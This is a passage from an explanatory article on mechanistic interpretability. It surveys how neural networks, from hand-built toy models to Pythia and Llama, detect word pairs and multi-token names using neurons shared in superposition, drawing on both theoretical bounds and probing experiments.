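In the subtractive network, all eight famous names produce the same two zeros. The signal is on for unknown pairs and off for known ones, and it doesn't show which athlete a known pair names. In a transformer, the two tokens would still be in the residual stream, but a later layer would have to combine them again to identify the athlete.

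A later layer could still use a signal like this as a gate, suppressing the additive neurons' response to "Peyton Ruth" while leaving their response to "Peyton Manning" unchanged. *Localising recognition* conjectures a similar role for a GPT-2 neuron, although that neuron responds to known pairs and these two respond to mixed-up ones.

The name task requires only a yes-or-no output, so training on it doesn't reward a network for tracking which athlete is named. Rick and Kyle expect purely additive solutions in networks that later use the athlete's identity, but they leave the search for such solutions to future work.

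Some support comes from a different task. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to output the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, each active only 2% of the time. With the usual squared error, the network handled half of the inputs well and ignored the rest. When they instead used the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, the network handled all 100 about equally well.

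It did so with a code much like the one for the athletes. Each input activated five to seven neurons, and each neuron was active for 10 to 12 inputs. For every pair of inputs that used the same number of neurons, the researchers moved one input's activations onto the other input's neurons. The strongest output was always the one for the input whose neurons received the activations, so the set of active neurons determined which output was strongest.

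This shows that training can find such a code when the output has to identify the input. But a bigram detector must combine two inputs, which this network did not have to do. The result also depended on how the researchers measured error, and language models train on yet another measure, the probability they give to the correct next token. Shi and colleagues mention a closer match, a 2025 study in which Adler and colleagues trained two-layer networks on formulas built by joining pairs of inputs with "and". The signs of the learned weights showed how those networks routed several formulas through shared neurons.

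### Names that belong to several athletes

No name appears twice in the list of athletes, but bigrams in real text can share words. For example, "real" occurs in "real estate" and "real life", and "life" also occurs in "still life". The post does not test shared names, but we can calculate what its two designs would do with them.

Suppose that Michael Phelps replaces Babe Ruth and takes over the code 000, while Michael Jordan keeps 111. The first name "Michael" now needs a weight of 1 to neurons 1, 2 and 3 for Phelps and to neurons 4, 5 and 6 for Jordan, so it is connected to all six. All three neurons for any last name that follows will then fire, so the network classifies "Michael" with each of the eight last names as famous, including "Michael Manning". Six of the eight classifications are wrong.

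The damage depends on how the codes are assigned, because a shared first name no longer narrows down any digit on which the athletes with that name differ. If the codes of Phelps and Jordan differed in only two digits, "Michael" would produce two wrong answers, but if they differed in one digit, it would produce none. A designer could give similar codes to athletes with the same first name, but athletes may also share last names, and grouping codes by first name can conflict with grouping them by last name.

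The vote count can also give the wrong answer when the first name and the last name each belong to more than one athlete. For example, a first name might have the codes 000 and 100, and a last name the codes 001 and 101. Their third digits never match, so no athlete has both names. But both neurons for the first digit fire, and the second digit adds one vote, which makes three, enough for "famous".

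Longer codes help only if few athletes share a name. Suppose the network uses random 20-digit codes, which take 40 neurons. A first name shared by two athletes would wrongly match an unrelated last name about 0.3% of the time. If ten athletes shared it, that would happen 98% of the time, because nearly every digit is 0 for some of the ten and 1 for others. A common word can easily belong to ten known bigrams, so a code in which each pair uses half of the neurons works poorly for language. Codes in which each pair uses only a few neurons would connect a common word to fewer neurons.

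The subtractive design has a different weakness. To store "real estate" and "real life", it must give "estate" and "life" the same score, opposite to that of "real". This is harmless with only these two pairs, because both are known. But storing "still life" as well forces "still" to have the same score as "real", so "still estate", which is not a known pair, also cancels.

In any chain of known pairs linked by shared words, all the first words get the same score and all the second words get its opposite, so the network accepts every combination of first and second words. If 300 known pairs link 100 first words and 100 second words into one chain, the network accepts all 10,000 combinations, 9,700 of them wrongly.

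Adding more cancelling neurons would not help. For any neuron that adds a contribution from each word, the earlier equation for cross matches gives

z(still, estate) = z(still, life) + z(real, estate) − z(real, life).

If the three known pairs on the right all give zero, "still estate" must also give zero. This holds for every set of scores, so a second pair of neurons would make the same mistakes as the first.

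A single ReLU neuron can separate the known pairs from the unknown one if known pairs may sum to zero or less, rather than exactly zero. Suppose "real" and "life" each have a weight of −1, and "still" and "estate" each have a weight of +1. Then "real life" sums to −2, "real estate" and "still life" sum to 0, and "still estate" sums to 2. The neuron is inactive on all three known pairs and active on "still estate", where its output counts as evidence against the pair. The subtractive design's second neuron, which is active on negative sums, cannot be used here because it would count as evidence against "real life".

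*Challenge*, a July 2026 LessWrong post by Linda and Lucius, uses this idea on a larger scale. Its networks learn to label random pairs of tokens correctly. Each token can appear in many pairs, and many pairs share a label. One neuron per label cannot work in general, for the same reason that one neuron cannot separate two stored pairs from both of their cross matches. So Linda and Lucius gave each label a set of neurons that partly overlaps with other labels' sets, and chose weights by hand to keep those neurons inactive for every pair with that label.

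For each neuron, they list the pairs on which it must not fire. They give a weight of −1 to the most frequent first and second tokens in that list. If a listed pair contains none of these, both of its tokens get 0. All other tokens get +1, which makes the neuron fire on as many other pairs as possible. Each active neuron then lowers the scores of its labels. The correct label has no active neurons, so its score stays at zero, while a wrong label usually gets a negative score.

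This method handles shared tokens, but not very efficiently. When 90% of the answers had to be right, trained networks stored about 9.7 times as many pairs as handmade networks of the same size. The ratio fell to about 3.5 when only the input weights were handmade and the output weights were trained.

Linda and Lucius also tested whether it matters how the network combines the two tokens. In most settings, networks that simply added a vector for each token stored more pairs than networks with learned attention, probably because attention was harder to train. This supports using plain addition in the name networks, at least for random pairs.

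The trained networks appeared to store pairs as patterns of active neurons, as the additive design does, but with graded activations instead of 0s and 1s. They did not seem to use the handmade method.

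## How few neurons can detect how many pairs

The athlete networks give one answer for each name, famous or not. A layer of a language model has to make thousands of such answers available at once, because later layers may need any of them. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni (2024) turned this into a mathematical problem called Universal AND. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) then developed the formal theory. The problem has m inputs, each on (1) or off (0), with at most s on at once. A network with one layer of ReLU neurons must compute, for every pair of inputs, whether both are on, using as few neurons as possible.

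A pair counts as computed if some weighted sum of the activations, plus a constant, is within a chosen error ε of the right answer on every allowed input. The error must be less than 1/4 to exclude weighted sums of the two inputs themselves, which can't show which words belong together because they obey the earlier equation for cross matches. For example, adding half of each input and subtracting 1/4 gives −0.25 when neither input is on, 0.25 when one is on and 0.75 when both are, so it is off by 1/4 in every case.

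### Neurons that read random subsets

The obvious solution gives each pair its own neuron, which computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). With 1,000 inputs there are 499,500 pairs, so this takes 499,500 neurons.

Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the inputs. They include each input with probability p, give the included inputs a weight of 1, and set the bias to −1. The neuron therefore outputs the number of its inputs that are on, minus one, or zero if fewer than two are on. To read a particular pair, a later component averages the outputs of the neurons connected to both inputs.

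With 10,000 neurons and p = 0.1, each neuron reads about 100 of the 1,000 inputs, and about 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 100 neurons read both inputs of any given pair. If only that pair is on, all 100 neurons output 1, so their average is 1. If one member of the pair is on together with an unrelated input, about 10 of the 100 neurons also read the unrelated input and fire falsely, so the average is about 0.1.

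The number of false responses varies by chance, usually between 4 and 16. Reaching 50 is so unlikely that it isn't expected to happen even once among the roughly one billion ways to choose a pair, one of its members and an unrelated input. A threshold of 0.5 therefore separates pairs from half matches, even with 50 times as many pairs as neurons.

More active inputs make this harder. The table gives the expected average when unrelated inputs are on as well.

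| Unrelated inputs on | Neither member on | One member on | Both members on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

With five unrelated inputs on, a half match reaches the threshold. A higher threshold would help only if the number of active inputs stays roughly constant. Bigrams are an easy case. If the inputs are just the previous and the current token, exactly two are on, so a half match always falls in the second row.

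### What the theorem says

Hänni and colleagues proved that, for a fixed s and a large m, about 1/ε² neurons (ignoring powers of log m) are enough to compute every pair to within ε. With d neurons, their proof sets p = (log m)²/√d, which keeps the error at most of order s²p when one or both members of a pair are on, and s³p² when neither is. Doubling the number of inputs roughly quadruples the number of pairs but hardly changes the number of neurons needed.

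The logarithms still matter at practical sizes. In the proof, each pair shares about (log m)⁴ neurons, which is 2,300 for 1,000 inputs, compared with 100 in the example. Reducing p to 0.1 would then take about 228,000 neurons. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to how large a layer has to be, although it is a good guide to how the requirement grows.

So few neurons are enough because no pair needs dedicated neurons. A later component can distinguish the pairs by averaging a different set of neurons for each one. Hänni and colleagues showed that every pair can be read from a wide enough layer even when the input weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution and the biases are zero. The readout for a pair adds the activations of neurons in which the two members' weights have the same sign and subtracts the rest. When both members are on, same-sign weights combine to give a larger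 positive or negative pre-activation, so those neurons are more active on average after the ReLU.

In such a layer, "real security" is as easy to read out as "real estate". Hänni and colleagues conclude that finding a feature with a linear probe, a weighted sum trained to detect it, is weak evidence that the model uses the feature. Universal AND by itself does not distinguish known pairs from unknown ones, because a pair becomes known only when a later component reads it.

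### Inputs that already overlap

The example gives each input a separate line into the layer. In a transformer, the inputs overlap in the residual stream, so a neuron also picks up interference from other inputs.

Suppose the 1,000 inputs have random directions in 768 dimensions, where a typical overlap is 0.036. With two inputs on, a neuron that reads 100 inputs sums about 200 such overlaps, which gives noise with a standard deviation of 0.51. A half match puts the pre-activation exactly at the threshold, so the noise makes the neuron fire about half the time. The average for a half match rises from 0.1 to about 0.28, while the average for a true pair stays near 1. With 10,000 inputs and the same p, each neuron reads 1,000 of them, and the average for a half match rises to about 0.7, which is high enough to cause a false positive at the old threshold.

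The same reasoning roughly limits the number of inputs. The noise stays manageable only if each neuron reads fewer inputs than the stream has dimensions, but p must be at least about 1/√d, or many pairs will have no neuron in common. With GPT-2's 768 dimensions and 3,072 neurons, these conditions allow about 768 × √3,072, or 43,000 inputs. GPT-2 has about 100,000, since each token in its vocabulary can be either the previous or the current one. Constants and logarithms could change this estimate a good deal, but this construction seems unable to compute every pair in one GPT-2 layer.

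If the stream and the layer both have width d, the limit becomes m = d^1.5, so the width must grow as m^(2/3). Hänni and colleagues give this figure in their abstract, but their single-layer theorem gives a smaller one, √m/ε². They also prove the m^(2/3) figure, with an extra factor of s², for deep networks that carry out many steps in a row. Small errors would otherwise grow from layer to layer in these networks, so the construction alternates computing layers with error-correction layers, which reduce the errors in the feature values.

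An error-correction layer suppresses interference in every feature without needing a signal that a pair is known. The evidence that language models contain anything like it is suggestive. Hänni and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Heimersheim and Mendel that small changes to GPT-2's activations barely affect its output. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) mentions later perturbation experiments by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim that suggest error correction for specific features in large language models.

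*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives exact thresholds for a related problem, in which a separate unit reads each pair directly from the stored vector. This setup saves no neurons, but the thresholds show how wide the vector has to be. With k of m features active, the required width depends on how one counts errors and where one sets the bias. The last column applies the paper's formulas to 20 active features out of 100,000.

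| Requirement | Bias | Width for very large m | Width in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of errors near zero | midway | 16 k log m | 4,640 |
| All outputs almost certainly right | midway | 8 k log m | 4,200 |
| Expected number of errors near zero | optimised | 4 k log m | 3,130 |
| All outputs almost certainly right | optimised | 2 k log m | 2,950 |

The eightfold difference in the limit shrinks to about 1.6-fold in the example. The limit assumes that log k is tiny compared with log m, which isn't true for 20 active features out of 100,000. All four widths are well above GPT-2's 768.

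Two details apply to bigrams too. The 20 active features form 190 true pairs but about two million half matches, so the best threshold is about 1.6 instead of 1.5, closer to the true pairs. Errors also come in clusters, because an absent feature with an unusually high reading can falsely complete pairs with many of the active features at once. The expected number of errors can therefore be high even when most inputs produce none.

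### A chosen list of pairs

Universal AND treats all pairs alike, but only some pairs are useful for a language model to detect, such as "real estate" but not "social estate". Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, studied the case of an arbitrary list of m′ pairs, with inputs, neurons and outputs all in superposition.

Adler and Shavit get their lower bound by counting parameter settings. A network that can handle any list needs a different setting for each one, because different lists require different outputs. In the earlier example, specifying which 25,000 of GPT-2's 2.5 billion possible pairs are on the list takes about 450,000 bits, or 18 per pair. Their main bound also counts the order of the outputs, which raises this to about 31 bits per pair. Since GPT-2's first MLP has 4.7 million weights, the list would easily fit. The same argument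 explains why Universal AND can manage with so few neurons. It detects all pairs, and there is only one such list, so the weights don't have to specify which pairs are on it.

A layer with n neurons and n inputs has n² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, the bound on bits implies a bound on neurons. The next table compares the results, leaving out constant factors.

| Task | Neurons | Source |
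|---|---|---|
| All pairs of m separate inputs | 1/ε², times powers of log m | Hänni and colleagues |
| All pairs of m overlapping inputs | √m/ε², times powers of log m | Hänni and colleagues |
| m′ listed pairs, construction | √m′ · log m′ | Adler and Shavit |
| m′ listed pairs, lower bound | √(m′ log m′) | Adler and Shavit |

For listed pairs, the construction is thus within a factor of √(log m′) of the best possible. It makes no errors and needs only a fixed number of layers, but it assumes that at most two inputs are on, and the number of neurons it needs grows exponentially as more are allowed. The lower bound also means that n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n listed pairs, whereas the number of features they can merely store can grow exponentially with n, as explained earlier.

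Adler and Shavit's construction assigns a random set of neurons to each listed pair and sends both members to those neurons, much as the additive athlete network assigns three neurons to each name. In Universal AND, each input instead has its own random set, and the neurons shared by two inputs' sets detect that pair. Hänni and colleagues also have a version that assigns neurons to pairs from a chosen list.

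Assigning neurons to pairs fails for inputs that belong to many pairs, because those inputs feed too many neurons, as "Michael" did when two athletes shared it. Adler and Shavit call an input "heavy" if it belongs to more than the fourth root of m′ pairs, which is about 13 in a list of 25,000. Many common words would exceed that. A separate part of the network handles pairs of two heavy inputs by giving each input a reusable code. Pairs that combine a heavy input with a light one are the hardest. They need an extra gate that detects when two heavy inputs are on together, because interference would otherwise overwhelm the signal.

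This is a proven case in which a dedicated signal limits false positives, but the signal shows only that two common inputs are both present, not whether they form a known pair. For pairs of light inputs, Adler and Shavit's construction does not need such a signal because it removes interference by averaging over a pair's neurons and applying thresholds.

The list also has to work under stricter conditions than a language model faces. Every detector must give the right answer on every combination of two inputs, so the detector for "real estate" must stay off for both "social estate" and "real security". A language model could use fewer neurons by allowing false positives on unseen combinations, since these barely affect its training loss. None of these bounds measures how many fewer neurons it would need.

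### Pairs in an attention head

The researchers who posed Universal AND also asked how many pairs an attention head can check. A head scores two positions by multiplying the vector at the current token, a matrix and the vector at an earlier token. To check for a pair, the matrix needs a term that adds 1 to the score when one feature of the pair is at the current token and the other at the earlier token. In GPT-2, each head works in 64 dimensions, so its matrix can combine at most 64 independent terms, enough to check about 64 unrelated pairs without overlap.

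If some error is acceptable, one can add a term for every pair on a much longer list and then compress the sum to 64 dimensions. Each term for an absent pair contributes a random error of about 1/√(768 × 64). With B pairs on the list, these errors add up to about √(B/49,152), so the signal is clearly larger than the error as long as B is well below 49,152. In general, the limit is roughly the head dimension times the residual dimension. An error of 0.2 allows about 2,000 pairs in one GPT-2 head. Each feature should belong to at most about 64 of these pairs, because partial matches cause larger errors.

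One reader objected that a head's output may limit it more than interference does. The attention score depends on both tokens, but the copied vector depends only on the earlier one. Suppose the list contains "social security" and "social media". At both "security" and "media", the head attends to "social" and copies the same vector, so the MLP still has to combine the two tokens to distinguish the pairs.

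The head can still weaken cross matches by attending less to "real" when "security" follows it than when "estate" does. A head with a long list could therefore reduce false positives even though it can't identify the pair.

### What trained networks do

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks on Universal AND, mostly with 1,000 neurons and 100 inputs, three of them on. The networks solved the task. Each neuron read every input, rather than a sparse random subset, and gave each input one of two weights, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest.

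For any given pair, the neurons fall into four groups. Both members have the positive weight in group A and the negative weight in group C. In group B1 only the first member has the positive weight, and in group B2 only the second. The table shows each group's output with a bias of 0.05 and no other inputs on.

| Members on | A | B1 | B2 | C | 4 × (A + C − B1 − B2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
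| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

On a half match, group A responds, but so does one of the B groups, whose neurons respond to one member of the pair without the other. The readout subtracts the B group's response, which cancels the half match. The same neuron belongs to group A for some pairs and to a B group for others, so this cancellation is specific to each pair and is not a general signal that a pair is known or unknown.

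Newgas estimates that the variance of the dense circuit's error is of order s²/d, compared with s/(√d (log m)²) for the sparse construction. The dense circuit is therefore better when few inputs are on and there are many neurons. The networks used the dense circuit even when they had enough neurons to give each pair its own. With ten or more inputs on and no more neurons than inputs, they often just added about 0.4 for each member of the pair that was on, which isn't an "and". In other cases, training left the input weights at their random starting values and changed only the readout. The theorem about random layers suggests this can work.

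Training here had two advantages that a language model lacks. Newgas gave every pair its own readout weights and balanced the loss so that inputs with neither, one or both members of the pair active counted equally.

An earlier, simpler task that doesn't involve pairs has led to a dispute about whether training produces computation in superposition. In this task, which Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025, a network with 50 neurons must compute the ReLU of 100 sparse inputs. A network that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the rest has a loss of 0.0833 per feature. Theirs had a lower loss, which seemed to show that it computed more functions than it had neurons.

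Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the improvement to the set-up. Braun and colleagues had given the 100 inputs random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space, and these directions overlapped slightly. The residual stream carried the inputs past the neurons, so each output also received small amounts of the other inputs. The neurons could lower the loss by compensating for this mixing.

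To test this, Bhagat and colleagues built an equivalent network in which the mixing was an explicit matrix they could change. With the matrix at zero, the network did no better than the baseline on sparse inputs. As they made the entries larger, the advantage grew, up to a point. When they took a network trained with mixing and continued its training without it, the loss immediately returned to the baseline. The network therefore needed the mixing to keep its advantage, not just to find a better solution during training.

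Heimersheim, a co-author of that critique, then returned to the task with Ferreira da Silva in the work with the fourth-power loss. They removed the residual connection, and with it the mixing, so mixing cannot explain why their network handled all 100 inputs about equally well. All five powers above 2 that they tried, from 2.5 to 8, spread the error evenly, so the result did not require the fourth power specifically. Under the fourth-power loss, the best solution without shared neurons had about 26 times the loss of the trained network. This is much better evidence than the original model provided, though it still depends on the choice of loss.

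The trained network also limited interference by scaling all its outputs down to about 81% of their correct size. Because the inputs shared neurons, each active input leaked into the outputs of inactive ones. Scaling down reduced these leaks but also weakened every true signal.

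## Word pairs spread over several neurons in the Pythia models

Most of the evidence so far comes from networks that researchers built by hand or trained on artificial tasks. Gurnee and colleagues looked for shared neurons in real language models and reported what they believed was the first example of neuron superposition in such models. They used seven models from Pythia, a family that the research group EleutherAI trained on the Pile, a large text collection. The smallest has 70 million parameters and 12,288 neurons, and the largest has 6.9 billion parameters and 524,288 neurons.

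### Searching for single neurons

An ordinary linear probe can give a weight to every neuron in a layer, so it shows only that the layer as a whole contains a piece of information. Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probes, which can give a weight to at most k neurons. With k = 1, the probe has to rely on a single neuron.

The researchers started with the thousand most common pairs of alphabetic tokens in the test portion of the Pile and removed pairs in which one word predicts the other with a probability of 0.3 or more. From the rest, they chose by hand 21 pairs that mean something different from their separate words, including "social security", "prime factors", "blood pressure" and "living room".

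For each pair XY, the design called for 2,000 short passages ending in XY, 4,000 ending in X followed by a different word, and 4,000 ending in Y preceded by a different word. For "social security", suitable contrasts would be "social media" and "national security". A neuron that responds to only one of the two words would do badly on this test. The probes used the activations at the last token of each passage. The search for pairs started at layer 1 because Pythia's attention and MLP run in parallel, so the MLP in layer 0 receives information only about the current token.

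For each of the 21 pairs, the researchers found many single neurons that separated it almost perfectly from the contrasts. But when they ran the models on much more text, the same neurons also fired for many kinds of unrelated phrases. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. One neuron in the 70-million-parameter model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". On 10 billion tokens of training text, 16 of its 20 strongest activations came from German words beginning with "Schönhe", so anyone who looked only at those 20 examples would have missed nearly everything else the neuron does.

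A neuron can pass the test and still be a poor detector. Suppose it fires on every "social security" and on one in a thousand other tokens. On the passages above, it would give 2,000 correct responses and about 8 false ones. If the pair occurs ten times in a million tokens of ordinary text, it would give 10 correct responses and about 1,000 false ones.

Adding the activations of several neurons solves much of this problem. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that all respond to "social security" and mostly stay off when only one of the words is present. Each also responds to other phrases, some more strongly than to "social security". Because those phrases differ from neuron to neuron, the sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination they observed. If each neuron fired falsely on one token in a thousand, independently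 of the others, all three would fire falsely together on only one in a billion.

This resembles the vote in the additive athlete network, except that the probe computed the sum, and the researchers did not show that a later layer of the model does the same. They tested the causal role of other neurons. In the smallest model, fixing a neuron for French text at zero raised the loss on French passages by 8% on average. They reported no such test for the word-pair neurons, so the evidence for those neurons is correlational.

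Sparse probes for the word pairs behaved much the same at every model size, although larger models might be expected to give each pair its own neuron. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that even small models learn these pairs and that larger ones represent them similarly.

### Signs of superposition in the weights

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for superposition without running any text through the models. To work out what it should look like, they considered n features of which exactly one is present at a time, and placed their directions evenly around a circle of radius α. Each feature has a neuron that reads along its direction and has a bias b. The neuron for the feature that is present receives α² + b, and its two neighbours receive α² cos(2π/n) + b. For these to equal 1 and 0, the construction needs

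α² = 1 / (1 − cos(2π/n))

b = −α² cos(2π/n)

All other neurons then receive negative amounts, which the ReLU sets to zero. The table shows the weights and biases for three values of n.

| Features on the circle | Length of each neuron's input weights | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | −0.45 |
| 100 | 22.5 | −506 |
| 25,000 | 5,630 | −31.7 million |

More crowding therefore requires larger weights and more negative biases. The researchers multiplied the two for every neuron in the seven models and found that this pattern stood out in the early layers. They concluded that roughly the first quarter of the MLP layers uses substantially more superposition than the rest.

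This is fairly weak evidence. A neuron that detects a single pair also needs a negative bias to stay off on half matches, so a layer of dedicated pair detectors could show a similar pattern. The circle also has one neuron for each feature, so it crowds features into the residual stream rather than into the neurons. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this second point and call the pattern suggestive. Like the two-neuron athlete network, the circle requires great precision. With 100 features, shrinking the stored vector by 0.2% erases the signal.

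A further experiment tested whether individual neurons recognise word pairs better than arbitrary directions in the layer. In layers 1 to 4 of Pythia 1B, the researchers compared the 50 best neurons for each pair with the 50 best from a set of randomly weighted sums of all the neurons in the layer. The single neurons were better at recognising the pairs. Usually between one and five of them stood out, though the rest of the 50 also did well. As the researchers gave a probe more neurons, its loss fell steadily and then levelled off. They suggest that the point where it levelled off may indicate how many neurons the model uses for a pair.

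The comparison is good evidence that training ties pairs to particular neurons. It does not show that the layer stores more features than it has neurons, because 21 pairs would fit easily into the 8,192 neurons of a Pythia 1B layer. Gurnee and colleagues support that claim by arguing that text contains far more names and phrases worth recognising than a model has neurons. This seems very likely, but they did not count the features.

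### Two kinds of interference

Gurnee and colleagues explain why word pairs suit superposition by distinguishing two kinds of interference. Alternating interference occurs when one feature is present and the model must distinguish it from another. Simultaneous interference occurs when both are present and the model must detect each at its correct strength.

Suppose features A and B have directions of length 1 with an overlap of 0.3. If only A is present, the reading for A is 1 and the reading for B is 0.3. A neuron that subtracts 0.3 and multiplies the result by 1/0.7 turns these into 1 and 0. If both are present, each reading is 1.3, and the same neuron gives 1.43, overstating both features. Correcting this takes a second neuron that subtracts any excess over 1. Alternating interference thus requires a model only to separate high readings from low ones, which a single threshold can do, while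 simultaneous interference also requires it to give the same output for high and medium readings.

Only one word pair can end at a given token, so two pairs never interfere by being present at once. A pair is also either present or absent, so a model does not have to distinguish a weak signal for one pair from a partial signal for another. A neuron needs only two pieces of evidence to detect a pair, which leaves a clear gap between a match and a half match. By contrast, a model may have to add up many small clues to tell whether a text is in French.

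Two different phrases cannot end at the same token if they have the same length. But "security number" and "social security number" can, so a model that stores both must represent them together.

### What exclusivity leaves out

The larger problem is that the one pair ending at a token is often not a stored pair. On "real security", the features for "real estate" and "social security" are both absent, so there is no simultaneous interference. But the argument that alternating interference is easy to handle assumes that false readings are weaker than true ones. This is true of half matches, whereas a cross match such as "real security" can give a neuron exactly the same input as a stored pair. Exclusivity does not prevent this, so the protection has to come from using several neurons.

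A rough calculation shows how much that helps. In the earlier example, a layer of 3,072 neurons stores 25,000 pairs. Suppose these pairs combine 2,500 first words with 2,500 second words, and each word belongs to ten pairs. If each pair has one neuron, a neuron serves about eight pairs and fires for about 58 cross matches, for a total of nearly 180,000 across the layer. If each pair instead has three randomly chosen neurons, and a later component requires all three to fire, only about 100 of the more than six million combinations that aren't stored still cause a false positive.

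| Neurons for each pair | Unknown combinations that cause a false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 180,000 |
| 3 | about 100 |

The calculation leaves out all other interference and assumes that no word is especially common. A word that belongs to 100 known pairs feeds about ten times as many neurons as a word that belongs to ten. If the word with 100 pairs replaces the first word of a stored pair, it is nearly a thousand times as likely as the word with ten to activate all three of that pair's neurons.

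The Pythia experiments give little evidence of how often this happens. Gurnee and colleagues call their contrast set easy because every passage in it shares a word with the target pair, so the probe is never tested on other phrases. Some of those passages may have been cross matches for a particular neuron, but both the contrast set and the wider sample on which they checked the three-neuron sum came from real text, which would contain few combinations like "social estate". The near-perfect separation therefore applies only to combinations that people write, and nobody fed the models recombined pairs to see which detectors would fire.

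### Unrelated phrases in one neuron

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2023) arrived at shared neurons in *JoMA* through a theory of how attention and the MLP develop together during training. They give examples from the two smallest Pythia models, including a neuron that fires for both "Every morning" and "In the realm of physics".

In Tian and colleagues' theory, a neuron learns a template of the earlier tokens that should accompany a particular current token, and a negative weight for the current token itself, which acts as a bias. When the current token is "morning", the neuron stays off unless the earlier tokens match the template well enough to outweigh that bias. If the vectors involved are at right angles, a neuron can store two such combinations by adding their weights together. They call this pattern superposition.

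Adding the weights also brings back cross matches. If "every" outweighs the negative weight of "morning", it will also outweigh an equal negative weight for "physics". Attention may reduce these matches, since the theory predicts that attention first learns to favour earlier tokens that often occur with the current one. Less of "every" would then reach the neuron at "physics". Tian and colleagues did not test this on mixed phrases.

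### Athletes in Pythia 2.8B

Names are convenient for testing mixed pairs because they are easy to recombine. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. They chose 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%.

Disabling parts of the model showed that attention in layers 0 and 1 brings the parts of the name together at its last token. The MLPs in layers 2 to 6 then convert the name into a vector that contains the sport. The model, reduced to these steps and a simple readout, was still right about 85% of the time. For two-token names, the input to these MLPs was close to the sum of one vector for the first name and one for the last name.

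The earlier proof about cross matches applies to such a sum. If a neuron in the first of these MLPs fires for both "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan", it must also fire for "Michael Duncan" or "Tim Jordan". The simplest remedy would be a vote among shared neurons, like the one in the additive athlete network. The Google DeepMind team tested this idea and rejected it in its simple form, for three reasons:

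- If every neuron worked directly from the two names, the five MLPs could work side by side. Cutting the connections between them made the predictions noticeably worse.
- A neuron that recognises an athlete should help the model recall everything it knows about him. For nine facts about Michael Jordan, the neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly not the ones that mattered for another.
- The neurons that supply the final readout should combine the two names themselves. The team measured how much more a signal responds to the full name than its responses to the separate names would predict. Typically, only about 23% of this excess arose in those neurons, and the rest came from earlier ones.

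The third measurement involved many choices about how to select and combine neurons, and the team warns against relying on it too heavily. Together, though, the tests make it fairly clear that the model needs several layers in sequence to recall an athlete's sport. Recognising "social security" may be simpler, since the model does not have to look up a fact about a person.

The team also considered a two-stage process in which early layers scramble the sum so that names with a shared part no longer look alike, and later layers match the scrambled name to a sport. To measure the scrambling, they compared the average MLP output for "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" with the average for "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan". If the outputs were purely additive, the two averages would be identical. Most of the trained MLPs removed 60% to 70% of this similarity, compared with 20% to 40% when the researchers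 shuffled the weights. Training had therefore made the layers better at separating recombined names.

The MLPs had larger outputs for known names than for names made by recombining first and last names, even in layer 1. Pure scrambling would treat both kinds of name alike. Among these Pythia studies, this comparison is the closest to a systematic test of cross matches, though it measured whole layers and not the detectors for particular names. The outputs could be larger because known names activate more detectors or because the model has a separate signal for known names, and the size of the output cannot distinguish between the two.

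According to a footnote in the same post, the MLP in layer 1 hardly affected which sport the model recalled, but it seemed to affect whether later attention heads attended to the name to extract a sport at all. That would make it part of a gate, with other layers supplying the sport itself. However, the team describes the signal as indicating whether the name belongs to an athlete, which is narrower than whether the model knows the name.

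Unlike the study of the 21 word pairs, this one includes a causal test of a shared neuron. A neuron in layer 5 responded more strongly to baseball players than to other athletes. When the team fixed the neuron's activation at its average, the model's loss on baseball players rose from 0.167 to 0.284. The neuron also fired on unrelated text, such as the word "External" in "External Links".

### How models merge tokens into words

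Research from 2025 and 2026 has focused mainly on words that a tokenizer splits into pieces. *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) found that, in most of the six models it examined, the geometry of merged words closely resembled that of a simple sum of the pieces.

A merged representation that closely resembles the sum of its parts can still contain a smaller component specific to the pair. If it were an exact sum, it would contain nothing specific to the pair, and the model could not treat "hot dog" as more than "hot" and "dog". The same study found that representations of merged words in all six models preserved the distinction between words whose meaning follows from their parts and words whose meaning does not.

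Busigin and Pinter found that three of layer 1's attention heads in Llama 2-7B account for most of the information that attention brings from the first piece. The output of these heads has an average cosine similarity of only 0.053 with the vector for the whole word. For two splits that share their first piece, the attention output is nearly the same whether the merge succeeds or fails. It therefore gives the MLP the identity of the preceding piece, but does not indicate that the combination is a known word.

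Busigin and Pinter then multiplied the output of layer 1's MLP by different factors. Without this output, the average similarity between the merged word and the model's own representation of it was 0.78. It rose smoothly to 0.95 at normal strength and fell at higher strengths. They conclude that the MLP does not act as a discrete gate. But they scaled the output after the neurons had already responded, so a smooth curve is compatible with neurons that switch on only above a threshold.

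A single direction in the early layers predicts whether a merge will succeed. Given one successful and one failed merge, a probe along this direction ranks them correctly 94% of the time for isolated words and 97% in natural text. This comes close to a signal that a combination is known, but the probe shows only that the information is present. Whether the model uses it to control other features remains untested.

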